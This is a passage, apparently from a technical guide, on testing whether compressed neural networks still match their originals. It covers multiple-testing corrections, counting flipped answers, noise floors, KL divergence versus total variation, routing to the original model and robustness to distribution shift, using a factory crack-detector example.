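A developer can make a test more sensitive by leaving out questions on which the uncompressed model gets the same outcome in repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed Llama model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and the outcome was the same every time on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out cut the test nearly in half but kept 86% of the questions on which a 4-bit version differed from the original in correctness.

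The shorter test saves time and is good for comparing many builds, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the full task. Losing the same number of correct answers on half as many questions lowers the score by nearly twice as many points, so a tolerance of 3 points on the full test doesn't apply to the shorter one.

### Testing many classes

Testing many classes separately, as in the ImageNet experiments, produces false positives. If compression harmed none of 30 classes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. vrfai, which publishes an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B, ran 30 tests and adjusted its p-values for this reason.

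The Bonferroni correction is simple but strict. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and detects more real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a study unrelated to compression, compared four pairs of classifiers. In one pair, 17 disagreements favoured one model and 6 favoured the other, giving a p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of the four, so Holm's method multiplied it by 3, raising it to 0.104, which was no longer significant.

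Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a harmful build of a compressed model look safe, because readers may mistake a loss that is no longer significant for an acceptable one. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, tested 24 builds of Qwen2.5-Coder on 542 programming tasks. For the smallest model, the 4-bit build solved 3.3 points fewer than the 16-bit one, with a p-value of 0.036 before Holm's correction and 0.142 after it. But the 90% interval for the loss ran from 0.9 to 5.7 points, past the 3-point margin, so Patodiya did not count the 4-bit build as non-inferior.

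A developer who requires every important class to pass its own non-inferiority test doesn't need a correction for multiple testing. A bad build passes only if its worst class passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, good builds fail more often. If five classes each have an 80% chance of passing, all five pass only about a third of the time. If the classes have 88% recall and the limit is 85%, restoring an 80% chance overall takes about 1,450 examples of each class instead of 820.

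To check whether a model got worse on any of several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results: pool all the drops and gains, compare the largest single loss with what chance would produce across that many benchmarks, or combine the separate p-values by Fisher's method. The choice can change the conclusion. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points over six benchmarks, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The largest-loss test gave 0.014, which suggests that the harm was concentrated in one benchmark. Flagging a model if any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. Multiplying the p-value by three corrects for this, and the result here, 0.042, is still below 0.05.

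### Repeated looks and the best of many builds

Looking at the results several times has a similar effect. A developer might run McNemar's test after every 200 parts, up to 1,000, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. If the models are equally good, this procedure wrongly finds a difference about 14% of the time. Stopping as soon as a build passes is just as unsafe. The simplest protection is to fix the number of parts in advance and analyse the results once.

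Reusing one test set to choose among builds is probably the more common mistake. Suppose the manufacturer makes ten builds that all have a true recall of 84%, too low to accept, and tests each on the same 100 cracked parts. If their errors were unrelated, the highest score would average about 90%. Builds made from one original tend to miss the same parts, which reduces the effect. If each pair of builds gave different results on a tenth of the parts, the highest score would still average about 87%.

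The manufacturer could choose the best build on one set of cracked parts and test that build once on another. It could also test all ten on one set and apply the Bonferroni correction, which allows each build only a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly. Keeping an 80% chance of passing a build with 88% recall then takes about 1,580 cracked parts instead of 820. Using separate sets takes about the same total if the selection set has around 760 parts. It also lets the manufacturer keep adjusting builds on the selection set without biasing the final test.

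Patodiya compared builds after seeing the results and applied Holm's correction over all 276 pairs. A 3-bit build of the 7B model solved 388 tasks and a 5-bit build of the 3B model solved 367, but the difference (p = 0.024) was not significant after the correction. Patodiya also chose the 3-point margin after seeing the data and lists this as a weakness, though the verdicts are the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

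A rebuild with a new calibration sample counts as another candidate, which a developer may overlook. Singh made 4-bit builds of four language models with two competing methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples from the same text collection, and tested them on two benchmarks. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. For the smallest Qwen model on MMLU, GPTQ's accuracy varied by 4.1 points across the five samples, while the average gap between the methods was 1.2 points.

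## Counting the answers that changed

A paired test uses drops and gains to judge whether a fall in the score is real. The same counts also measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. The score can't do that, because drops and gains cancel in it:

score change = (gains − drops) / number of items

Suppose a compressed model is tested on 1,000 items. It gets 27 right that the original got wrong (gains) and 33 wrong that the original got right (drops). Its score falls by 6 / 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, even though 60 answers changed between right and wrong. A model with 270 gains and 276 drops would have the same 0.6-point fall.

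A *flip* occurs when the two models give different answers to the same input. With two classes, as in the crack detector, every flip is a drop or a gain. With more classes, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another without changing the score. Only some studies count those switches, so two published flip rates may not be comparable.

### Why drops and gains nearly cancel

Hooker and colleagues first counted changed predictions in pruned image classifiers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues later introduced the measure for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested six ways of quantizing a model on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another, which they left out, would have raised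 their MMLU figures by another 43%.

Gains are nearly as common as drops, which is odd because a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. The gap tends to be smaller when the original model is wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the original's wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

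Gains can offset drops only if the original is wrong fairly often. If the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, those two rates give 30 drops and 53 changed wrong answers, and the score holds steady if a little over half of those 53 change to the right option. If the original gets 950 right, the same rates give about 48 drops and at most 7 gains. So when the original is very accurate, a high flip count almost always means the compressed model is worse.

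*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports a count of flips on a larger scale. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two of Cloudflare's Clef models, which choose one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 public questions. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 27 billion weights and got 83.7% right before compression. vLLM, like llama.cpp, is a program for running language models.

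| Build | Flips | Drops | Gains | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, llama.cpp | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit, vLLM | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit, llama.cpp | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit, vLLM | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The 4-bit llama.cpp build is the most accurate of the four, with six fewer right answers than the original. But it got 436 questions wrong that the original got right.

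### Only the flips need labels

You can find flips without labels, and you need to label only the flipped items to sort them into drops and gains. This can save a lot of labeling when the class that matters is rare.

Suppose the manufacturer runs the original crack detector and the 8-bit one on ten days' production, 100,000 parts, and they disagree on 300. At three minutes a part, an inspector can examine those in 15 hours. Examining every part would take 5,000 hours. The inspector finds:

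| | Only the original was right (drops) | Only the 8-bit model was right (gains) |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts | 35 | 15 |
| Sound parts | 145 | 105 |

The 8-bit model misses 20 more cracks than the original and raises 40 more false alarms. If about 1,000 of the parts are cracked, recall has fallen by 2 percentage points. Cracks that both models miss never appear among the changed answers, so the manufacturer still needs a labelled test to measure the 8-bit model's recall.

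### Measure the noise floor first

A model can flip some of its answers even without compression. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied answers. The order can depend on the program that runs the model, the *batch size* (how many inputs it processes together) and the low-level routine, or *kernel*, it uses. The *noise floor* is the number of flips that changes in these factors cause on their own.

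Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it on 2,400 of their questions, using one computer. They ran the uncompressed 16-bit models in Transformers, llama.cpp and vLLM, with Transformers as the reference. The table gives the number of flips for the two Clef models.

| What changed | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM | 0 | 4 |
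| Restart, 8-bit, vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit, vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Transformers to llama.cpp, 16-bit | 6 | 16 |
| Transformers to vLLM, 16-bit | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for some layers | 10 | 14 |
| **Rounding to 8 bits, llama.cpp** | 21 | 25 |
| **Rounding to 8 bits, vLLM** | 51 | 39 |
| **Rounding to 4 bits, llama.cpp** | 139 | 84 |
| **Rounding to 4 bits, vLLM** | 139 | 136 |

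Rounding to 4 bits causes far more flips than anything else in the table. In llama.cpp, a restarted model gave identical output on every question, so the 21 and 25 flips after rounding to 8 bits come from the rounding. Restarting the 4-bit model in vLLM causes about as many flips, but that isn't the right comparison for someone who uses llama.cpp, because the number of flips from a restart depends on the build and the program. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that 8-bit rounding in vLLM would cause no more flips than a restart, but it caused many more.

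One restart may not be enough to find the floor. When the 4-bit vLLM build of the larger model was started a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 answers and from the first on 22. The cause was not established, but one possibility is that the first run prepared its calculations from scratch, while the later two loaded them from a saved copy. The number of flips against the original hardly changed across the three runs, at 137, 139 and 137.

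Subtracting the floor from the flip count doesn't work, because flips from rounding and flips from a change of program don't simply add up. On the smaller model, the 8-bit vLLM build differed from the 16-bit model in vLLM on 51 answers and from the 16-bit model in Transformers on 47, even though the second comparison also includes a change of program. The 31,275-question table above includes a change of program too. Its reference ran in Transformers, and moving the uncompressed model to llama.cpp flipped 156 answers, so the 264 flips of the 8-bit llama.cpp build probably overstate the effect of rounding.

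Other set-ups can have a floor of zero. Khan and Tiwari reran the uncompressed text classifier Laya on one graphics card with several batch sizes and with the rows in reverse order, and found no flips in 2,294 answers. They regard this as a lower bound because they kept the program and device the same. By contrast, Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of graphics cards and the batch size.

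For a fair flip count, the original and the compressed model must therefore run in the same program, on the same machine and with the same batch size. The tester should also restart the compressed model at least twice and report the largest difference between any two runs. The manufacturer can't run the original beside the conveyor belt, so it should compare the two models on the larger computer. It can then measure the effect of the hardware separately by comparing the compressed model's answers on the two computers.

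### KL divergence and total variation

A flip count depends only on the top answer. *KL divergence* and *total variation* compare all the probabilities, so they also register changes that haven't altered an answer. If the original gives class *i* the probability p(i) and the compressed model gives it q(i), then for one input:

KL divergence = sum over classes of p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

total variation = ½ × sum over classes of |p(i) − q(i)|

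Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly, and testers usually average them over many inputs. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's probabilities into the other's, so it can't exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and as Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, a few very small probabilities can dominate it.

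Here are three photographs for which compression moves the crack detector's probabilities by the same ten points.

| Original: sound / cracked | Compressed: sound / cracked | Total variation | KL divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 89% / 11% | 0.10 | 0.081 | Same |
| 70% / 30% | 60% / 40% | 0.10 | 0.022 | Same |
| 52% / 48% | 42% / 58% | 0.10 | 0.020 | Changed |

The only photograph whose answer changes has the lowest KL divergence. Neither measure can predict what happens to a single input without the original network's probabilities, but the average over many inputs can be informative.

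In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested how well each average predicts the flip rate, using 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed versions of 19 language models and five collections of text. Each version read the same text as its original. At each position, Felicio compared the two models' probabilities for the next token and checked whether they gave the same token the highest probability.

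The share of positions where the answer changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the versions. A simple case shows why the ratio might be near 1. Suppose the crack detector's "cracked" probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compression moves each one up or down by 5 points at random. An answer can change only if its probability is within 5 points of 50%. That is true of 10% of the probabilities, and half of those move across 50%, so 5% of answers change. The total variation is also 0.05, so the ratio is 1.

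KL divergence was harder to convert into a flip rate. The flip rate grew roughly with the square root of KL, and the multiplier varied fourfold between combinations of model and text. The square root appears because a small error in the scores changes the gaps between them in proportion, while KL grows with the square of the error. Halving the error halves the flips but cuts KL to a quarter, so an improvement in KL looks bigger than it is. In one family of models, training with quantization cut KL to 29–57% of its value after ordinary quantization, but cut the flip rate only to 55–77%.

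Most of the variation in the multiplier comes from averaging. Suppose two texts have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average square root of the KL is 0.1. In the second, a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have zero, so the average square root is 0.05. The second text would have about half as many flips. The divergence was concentrated in this way on mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens.

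This matters most to someone comparing published figures. Felicio looked at pairs of compressed models, across different original models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL ranked the two in the wrong order in 11% of pairs, and total variation did so in 1%. When the original model and the text were the same, KL was wrong in 0.2% of pairs.

Flips and total variation aren't always nearly equal. On code, one new model had a median ratio of 0.91. Khan and Tiwari found a median of 0.92 when they rounded Laya's weights, but deleting the top eight layers produced a total variation of 0.61 and changed only 2.4% of answers. The probabilities had flattened, but the top option mostly stayed the same. With seven layers deleted, Laya's average confidence in its answer fell from 92% to 35%, which would break any system that acts only on confident answers.

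The probabilities being compared also have to be the ones that decide the answer. Qamar and colleagues compared a language model with its 4-bit version on questions with two possible answers. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and 4.84% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Total variation between the two models' probabilities was 0.56, but they measured it over every token the model could produce after the question, and most of those tokens had nothing to do with choosing between the two answers.

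Felicio advises counting flips directly whenever both models can run on the task, since that takes no more work than measuring a divergence. Total variation is useful when reading other people's reports.

### KL divergence can't rank the good builds

People often use KL divergence to choose a build without running slow benchmarks. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues tested this in *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) on 28 quantized builds of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They ranked the builds by KL and by average benchmark score. A *rank correlation* of −1 would mean higher KL always went with a lower score, and 0 would mean no relation.

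| | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Builds close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Clearly degraded builds | −0.80 | −0.94 |

KL separated good builds from damaged ones but didn't help choose among the good ones. The −0.24 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The result was much the same for 14 variants of the measurement, including perplexity and the share of matching top tokens.

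The researchers set the boundary of the near-original group at a KL below which they could detect no relation, so finding no relation within that group sounds circular. They therefore repeated the analysis with builds that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. Each group still had only 16 to 22 builds. Scores among good builds also differ very little, so benchmark noise may explain some of the missing correlation.

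Their explanation goes back to drops and gains. They rewrite the score change as

score change = flips × (2f − 1) / number of items

Here a flip is an answer that changed between right and wrong, and f is the share of flips that are gains. In the earlier example, f is 27 / 60, or 0.45, and 60 × (−0.1) / 1,000 again gives −0.6 points. Among the near-original builds, KL correlated with the number of flips (rank correlation 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but much less closely with f. In an extreme case reported by Felicio, two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points on school mathematics and the other gained 4.8.

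KL is still a good way to discard badly damaged builds. The cutoffs in the study, 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, apply only to those models and the text the study used. A developer choosing among the remaining builds needs their results on the task.

### When the top answer must survive

As noted at the start, an answer always survives compression if its score gap is more than twice the largest change in any score. To see why, call that largest change *e*. In the worst case, the top score falls by *e* and a rival's score rises by *e*:

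new gap ≥ old gap − 2e

If the old gap is more than 2e, the new gap is still positive. In the earlier four-weight example, the 4-bit weights moved the "sound" score by 0.11, so a gap above 0.22 would have been safe. With a smaller gap, an error of that size could change the answer, but it won't always.

The rule can also be too cautious. If compression raised every score by 5, *e* would be 5, but no answer would change, because the answer depends only on how the scores compare with the top score.

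In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) used the rule to explain why the same rounding does little harm in one task and a lot in another. They rounded networks to 4 bits and used them both to classify inputs and to search a collection for the closest match. Rounding changed the classification answer for 3% to 6% of inputs and the top search result for 33% to 46% of queries. When other search models are included, the range for top search results is 14% to 46%.

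The difference between classification and search comes from training. A classifier learns to score the right class above every other class, which opens a wide gap. A search model learns to rank the right document above a sample of wrong ones, and nothing in that training pushes the best match away from the second best. Zhou and colleagues divided each gap by 2e, so a value of at least 1 means the answer is safe from change. The median was 5.73 for classification and 0.081 for search. The usual scores reflected few of the changed answers. In one image-search system, 24.6% of top results changed and one right answer in nine became wrong. The share of queries with the right image on top fell by only 1.3%, because almost as many wrong answers became right.

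### Sending doubtful inputs to the original

In use, only the compressed model runs, so nobody knows *e* for a new input. Zhou and colleagues estimate a safe gap in advance:

1. Run both models on a sample of unlabelled inputs.
2. For each input, take the compressed model's top class and find the most that compression raised its score relative to any other class.
3. Choose a threshold that 95% of these figures do not exceed. With 999 inputs, it is the 950th smallest.
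4. In use, accept the compressed model's answer if the gap between its own two highest scores is at least the threshold.

This works because a new top class can only have overtaken the old one if compression raised its score, relative to the old one's, by at least the lead it now has. If new inputs come from the same source as the sample, the check will accept a changed answer on no more than about 5% of them. When Zhou and colleagues set this limit at 10%, the check accepted 85.2% of inputs to an image classifier, and the answers to 1.47% of those had changed. For text search, it accepted only 11.3% of queries, and none of their answers had changed.

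The rejected inputs can go to the original model. Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of inputs with the smallest gaps, which recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy that three classifiers had lost. Sending a tenth recovered 62% to 76%, and sending half recovered 97% to 99%. If the compressed model runs 4.5 times as fast as the original, sending a quarter takes 1 / 4.5 + 0.25, or 47%, of the time needed to run the original on everything. Blagojevich and Sunderland instead used the probability of the top answer to choose which inputs to send. Sending 17% to 18% of the public questions gave 99.5% to 99.7% agreement with the original, but they had to send 26% to 30% of their own company's data.

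Compression can change even answers the original model was highly confident about. A 4-bit build of the smaller Clef model changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident.

Routing doesn't help when nearly every input is doubtful, as in search, where the gap at 4 bits was below 2e for 94% to 100% of queries. For search, Zhou and colleagues give more bits to the layers that affect the gap most. They round one layer at a time, measure how much the gap changes on 128 queries, and give 4 bits to the most sensitive layers and 3 bits to the rest. Using 3.5 bits on average gave 60% to 73% of the benefit of using 4 bits everywhere instead of 3.

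Routing would require the factory to keep using the larger computer that compression was supposed to replace. This would be worth the cost only if the manufacturer could rent that computer per photograph and few photographs needed it.

### Proving that two networks agree

Testing covers only the inputs tested, whereas a *formal equivalence checker* tries to prove something about every input in a region, such as all photographs whose pixels differ by at most 1% from a given one. It calculates, layer by layer, the possible range of each network's activations and of the differences between the two networks' activations. These ranges are wider than necessary because exact ones are too hard to compute. If the range at the output is still acceptable, the proof is complete. Otherwise the checker splits the region and tries each piece, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

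In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) describe two properties that a checker can prove, that no output differs by more than a fixed amount and that both networks always give the same top answer. They show that the second is as hard to prove in the worst case as the first, and every known method can take exponential time. Tracking the differences between the networks made proofs of the first property more than ten times faster in most comparisons but didn't help with the second. They therefore proposed a weaker guarantee that applies only where the classification is confident. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose checker.

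A proven limit on the difference also makes the score-gap rule a guarantee. If compression can't move any score by more than *e* for any input in the region, then every input there with an original gap above 2*e* keeps its answer.

A proof that a compressed network stays close to the original across a whole region of inputs fails if there is a single exception, however rare. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that the two networks stay close on at least a chosen share of the region. A developer could then distinguish a network that strays on 0.5% of inputs from one that strays on 10%, although both would fail the stricter test. The method handles pruned networks by putting zeros in place of the missing neurons. However, the share is measured over a simple distribution, such as uniform noise around one input, and real photographs don't vary like that.

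Network size is the main obstacle to formal proof. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), checking even one network with more than a few million neurons remains difficult. Li and colleagues used a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes an attempt to save time by reusing proofs about the original network when checking the compressed one. This worked better for quantized networks than for pruned ones, but the overall speed was still disappointing. For now, formal proof suits small controllers and sensors, and may be worth considering for a very small crack detector. It would show only that the compressed model matches the original near the chosen photographs.

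### When a changed answer matters

One objection to counting flips is that a changed answer is not necessarily worse. Dutta and colleagues accept this, describing flips as a warning that may not lead to any visible loss. They say that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the real task.

The objection is strong in the factory, where each part passes the camera once and nobody sees the answer the original network would have given. On balance, the 300 flips add 20 missed cracks, at €40 each, and 40 false alarms, at €2 each. That comes to €880 over ten days, or €88 a day, against a saving of €150. The other flips cancel, provided that the cracks only the compressed network catches are as serious as those only the original catches, which the inspector can check because he has the parts.

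In search, the changes were mostly for the worse. When the original's top result was relevant and compression changed it, the new one was irrelevant 66% of the time, across six models and six quantization methods. But there are also uses in which any change costs something, even if the new answer is equally good:

- A company may have tested or certified the original at length, as with the space robots described earlier. Each flip is a case that those tests no longer cover.
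- In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which is faster than having the large one write everything. The large model discards any drafted token that it would not have chosen, so flips cost time. Felicio found that total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.
- One component's output may feed another. Zhou and colleagues quantized only the search part of a question-answering system, and 24% to 32% of the final answers changed, although accuracy moved by at most 1.6 points.
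- Two servers may run the same model at different precisions, so that a customer who asks twice gets two answers.

For these uses, the developer should set a limit on flips before testing, as with recall. The limit has to be above the noise floor. If restarting the original changes 0.2% of its answers, the original would fail a limit of 0.1%.

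## Testing on data unlike the test set

The tests so far rely on test photographs that resemble the ones the model will process in use. On a production line, lamps fade, someone replaces a camera, or a new supplier delivers metal with a duller finish. *Distribution shift* is any such difference between the test data and the data a model processes in use. Uncompressed networks also perform worse under shift, so compression isn't necessarily the cause of a poor score on unfamiliar data.

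### The extra loss

Suppose the example factory adds a night shift with weaker lamps. The manufacturer photographs the same 100 cracked parts in normal and dim light, then runs the original crack detector and its 8-bit version on both sets of photos.

| Recall on cracked parts | Normal light | Dim light | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| 8-bit | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
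| Gap between them | 2 points | 11 points | |

The *extra loss* is the growth in the gap:

extra loss = gap on unfamiliar data − gap on familiar data = 11 − 2 = 9 points

The original model loses 9 points in dim light, and the 8-bit model loses 18. Better lamps, or retraining the original on dim photographs, should help both models. A different compression method can only close the gap between them.

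If a third of each day's parts go through at night, the original misses about 13 of the day's 100 cracked parts and the 8-bit model misses 18. The buyer's limit is 15, so the original would still be good enough. The 8-bit model wouldn't, even though it would have passed a test in normal light.

With 100 parts, the estimate of the extra loss is very uncertain. Suppose the dim photographs give 14 drops and 3 gains, and the normal ones give 4 drops and 2 gains. The standard errors of the two gaps are then 4.0 and 2.4 points, and the 90% interval for the extra loss runs from about 1 to 17 points. Compression probably does extra harm in dim light, but the manufacturer needs to test more cracked parts to know how much.

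### Corrupted and naturally difficult photographs

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, to measure this for pruned networks. They trained the networks only on uncorrupted photographs. The last column is calculated from their results using the formula above.

| Test photographs | Original's accuracy | 90% pruned | Extra loss |
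|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.68% | 72.60% | |
| Contrast changed | 42.30% | 38.04% | 0.2 points |
| Brightness changed | 69.49% | 64.12% | 1.3 points |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 32.88% | 8.5 points |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 30.80% | 8.9 points |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | 12.9 points |

On the seven other corruptions, the extra loss was 2 points or less. Nearly all the extra harm from pruning occurred on noisy images, which matters for the night shift because dim light makes camera images grainy. Removing only 70% of the weights did much less damage, with an extra loss of 2.7 points on impulse noise.

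Hooker and colleagues report the losses as shares of the original network's accuracy, which makes the effect look broader. By that measure, the pruned networks lost 10% on the contrast images and 5% on unaltered ones, though they lost almost the same number of points on both. The factory should use points, because each point of recall lost means one more missed crack a day.

They also tested on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that people collected because networks tend to get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36% after compression, a relative drop of 60%. The original network classified about 67 photographs correctly and the compressed one about 27, so neither was useful on this set.

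*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared networks before and after quantization on ordinary and shifted data. The study covered 4 datasets of images and text, 8 network architectures and 42 shifted test sets, and used Google's and Apple's tools for phones to round each network to 8 or 16 bits. In 241 of 294 comparisons, more answers changed on the shifted data than on the ordinary test data. The largest increase was in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Rounding it to 8 bits changed 14 of 10,000 answers on ordinary digits and 542 on digits with artificial fog.

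Accuracy was less predictable. An 8-bit network for CIFAR-10 was 0.36 points more accurate than its original on ordinary photographs but 2.67 points less accurate on noisy ones. In about 30% of the comparisons on artificially corrupted images, however, the quantized network was more accurate than the original.

The gap between the original and compressed networks can even be smaller on data unlike the test set. Hu and colleagues rounded a DenseNet-121 that identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras to 8 bits. It lost 18.96 points on ordinary test photographs and 10.91 on photographs from other cameras. The smaller gap doesn't show that the network is robust, because rounding had already badly damaged it.

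### Why unfamiliar inputs suffer more

One cause is a mismatch with the calibration data. Suppose one layer of the crack detector produced activations between 0 and 4 on the calibration photographs. At 8 bits, the software divides that range into 255 steps of about 0.016. If dim photographs produce activations no higher than 0.2, they use only 13 of the steps, and the rounding is about as coarse as with 4 bits. Glare can instead push activations above the range. The software clips an activation of 6 to 4, which makes it identical to an activation that was 4 to begin with.

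This can happen only if the software fixes the activation ranges in advance. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded only the weights and used no calibration data, so the same effect can't explain their results. They tested DeiT-small, an ImageNet classifier, on ordinary photographs and on four severe corruptions: low contrast and three kinds of noise.

| Weights | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted, average of four | Extra loss |
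|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.85% | 33.96% | |
| 4-bit | 78.94% | 29.49% | 3.6 points |
| 3-bit | 73.61% | 12.05% | 15.7 points |
| 2-bit | 4.61% | 0.21% | −41.5 points |

The 4-bit model lost less than a point of accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a developer who tested only those would probably have accepted it. These are the corruptions with the largest losses, so the average over all corruptions would be smaller. The extra loss in the 2-bit row is negative because the model had almost no accuracy left to lose. The formula is meaningful only when both models still work on the ordinary data.

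A second cause is that networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Their top two scores are closer together, so the same rounding error changes more answers. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest probabilities was the best of four measures for telling changed answers from unchanged ones. Adding the inputs whose answers had changed to the training data fixed some answers but changed others, so the total number of changed answers didn't fall.

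Pruning may do harm in a third way, by removing weights that the network needs for unusual cases. Hooker and colleagues suggest this, but they infer it from the photographs most affected by pruning, which were often atypical. Some ways of pruning have the opposite effect.

### When compression makes a network more robust

*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of pruning. The researchers applied each to five networks, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights, and trained every combination five times on CIFAR-10. They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on copies corrupted in 15 different ways.

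| Type of pruning | How it works | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Remove small weights during or after training, then continue training | Worse than the unpruned network, especially after heavy pruning |
| Rewinding | Train fully, prune, return to an early stage of training and train again, several times | Moderately better |
| Pruning at the start | Choose which random starting weights to keep and never train their values | Clearly better, sometimes with slightly lower ordinary accuracy |

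This is consistent with the results of Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual magnitude pruning, a traditional method that also lowered robustness in *A Winning Hand*. The third type of pruning worked best in networks that were large for the task, and CIFAR-10 is a simpler task than ImageNet, with 10 classes instead of 1,000. Diffenderfer and colleagues say it is still unclear why only some methods help.

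A developer who receives a finished network can't easily copy these results, because the successful methods need the training data and either repeated training or a search that starts from random weights. The memory savings also depend on special hardware. A developer who still has the training data could try rewinding, and should compare the result with an unpruned network trained on the same data with the same augmentation.

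Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantization methods to 10 models such as CLIP, which classify a photograph by matching it to written descriptions. Across more than 700,000 evaluations, quantization often made the models more robust to noise, but it made them worse on natural shifts, such as sketches and other renderings of familiar objects. It also made them rely more on misleading cues, such as an animal's usual surroundings.

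Their explanation is that rounding error drowns out the faint, detailed patterns inside the network and leaves the strong, coarse ones. Noise also disturbs fine detail, so a network that relies less on detail is less affected by noise. This fits badly with *Recti-Q*, in which noise was among the worst corruptions for a 4-bit model. The experiments used different models and bit widths, and half of the 16 methods involved further training. Without an experiment that separates these factors, it isn't safe to assume that compressing a new model will make it more robust to noise.

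### Detecting objects at night and in noise

*Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021) is the closest real parallel to the factory's night shift. Cygert and Czyżewski trained detectors on daytime street photographs from European cities, removed 70% of the filters, and tested the detectors on daytime and nighttime scenes. The scores are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

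| Training | Original, day | Pruned, day | Original, night | Pruned, night | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.468 | 0.431 | 0.392 | 0.340 | 0.015 |
| With altered photographs | 0.456 | 0.418 | 0.419 | 0.381 | 0 |

For the second row, they randomly changed the colours of the training photographs and added blur and noise. This made both models slightly less accurate by day but more accurate at night, and it removed the extra loss. The manufacturer could do the same if it is willing to retrain.

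Cygert and Czyżewski also broke down the scores by class on a separate set of daytime street scenes. Pruning 70% of the filters cut the score for trains from 0.222 to 0.100, but for cars only from 0.577 to 0.559. They did not publish this breakdown for the night photographs, so the average there could hide a similar loss.

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested 8-bit versions of the detector YOLO12 in five sizes. They set the activation ranges in advance using 1,000 clean photographs. The gaps below, between each original and its 8-bit version, come from their published scores.

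| Size of YOLO12 | Gap on clean photographs | Gap with medium noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| Small | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Medium | 0.037 | 0.047 |
| Large | 0.027 | 0.020 |
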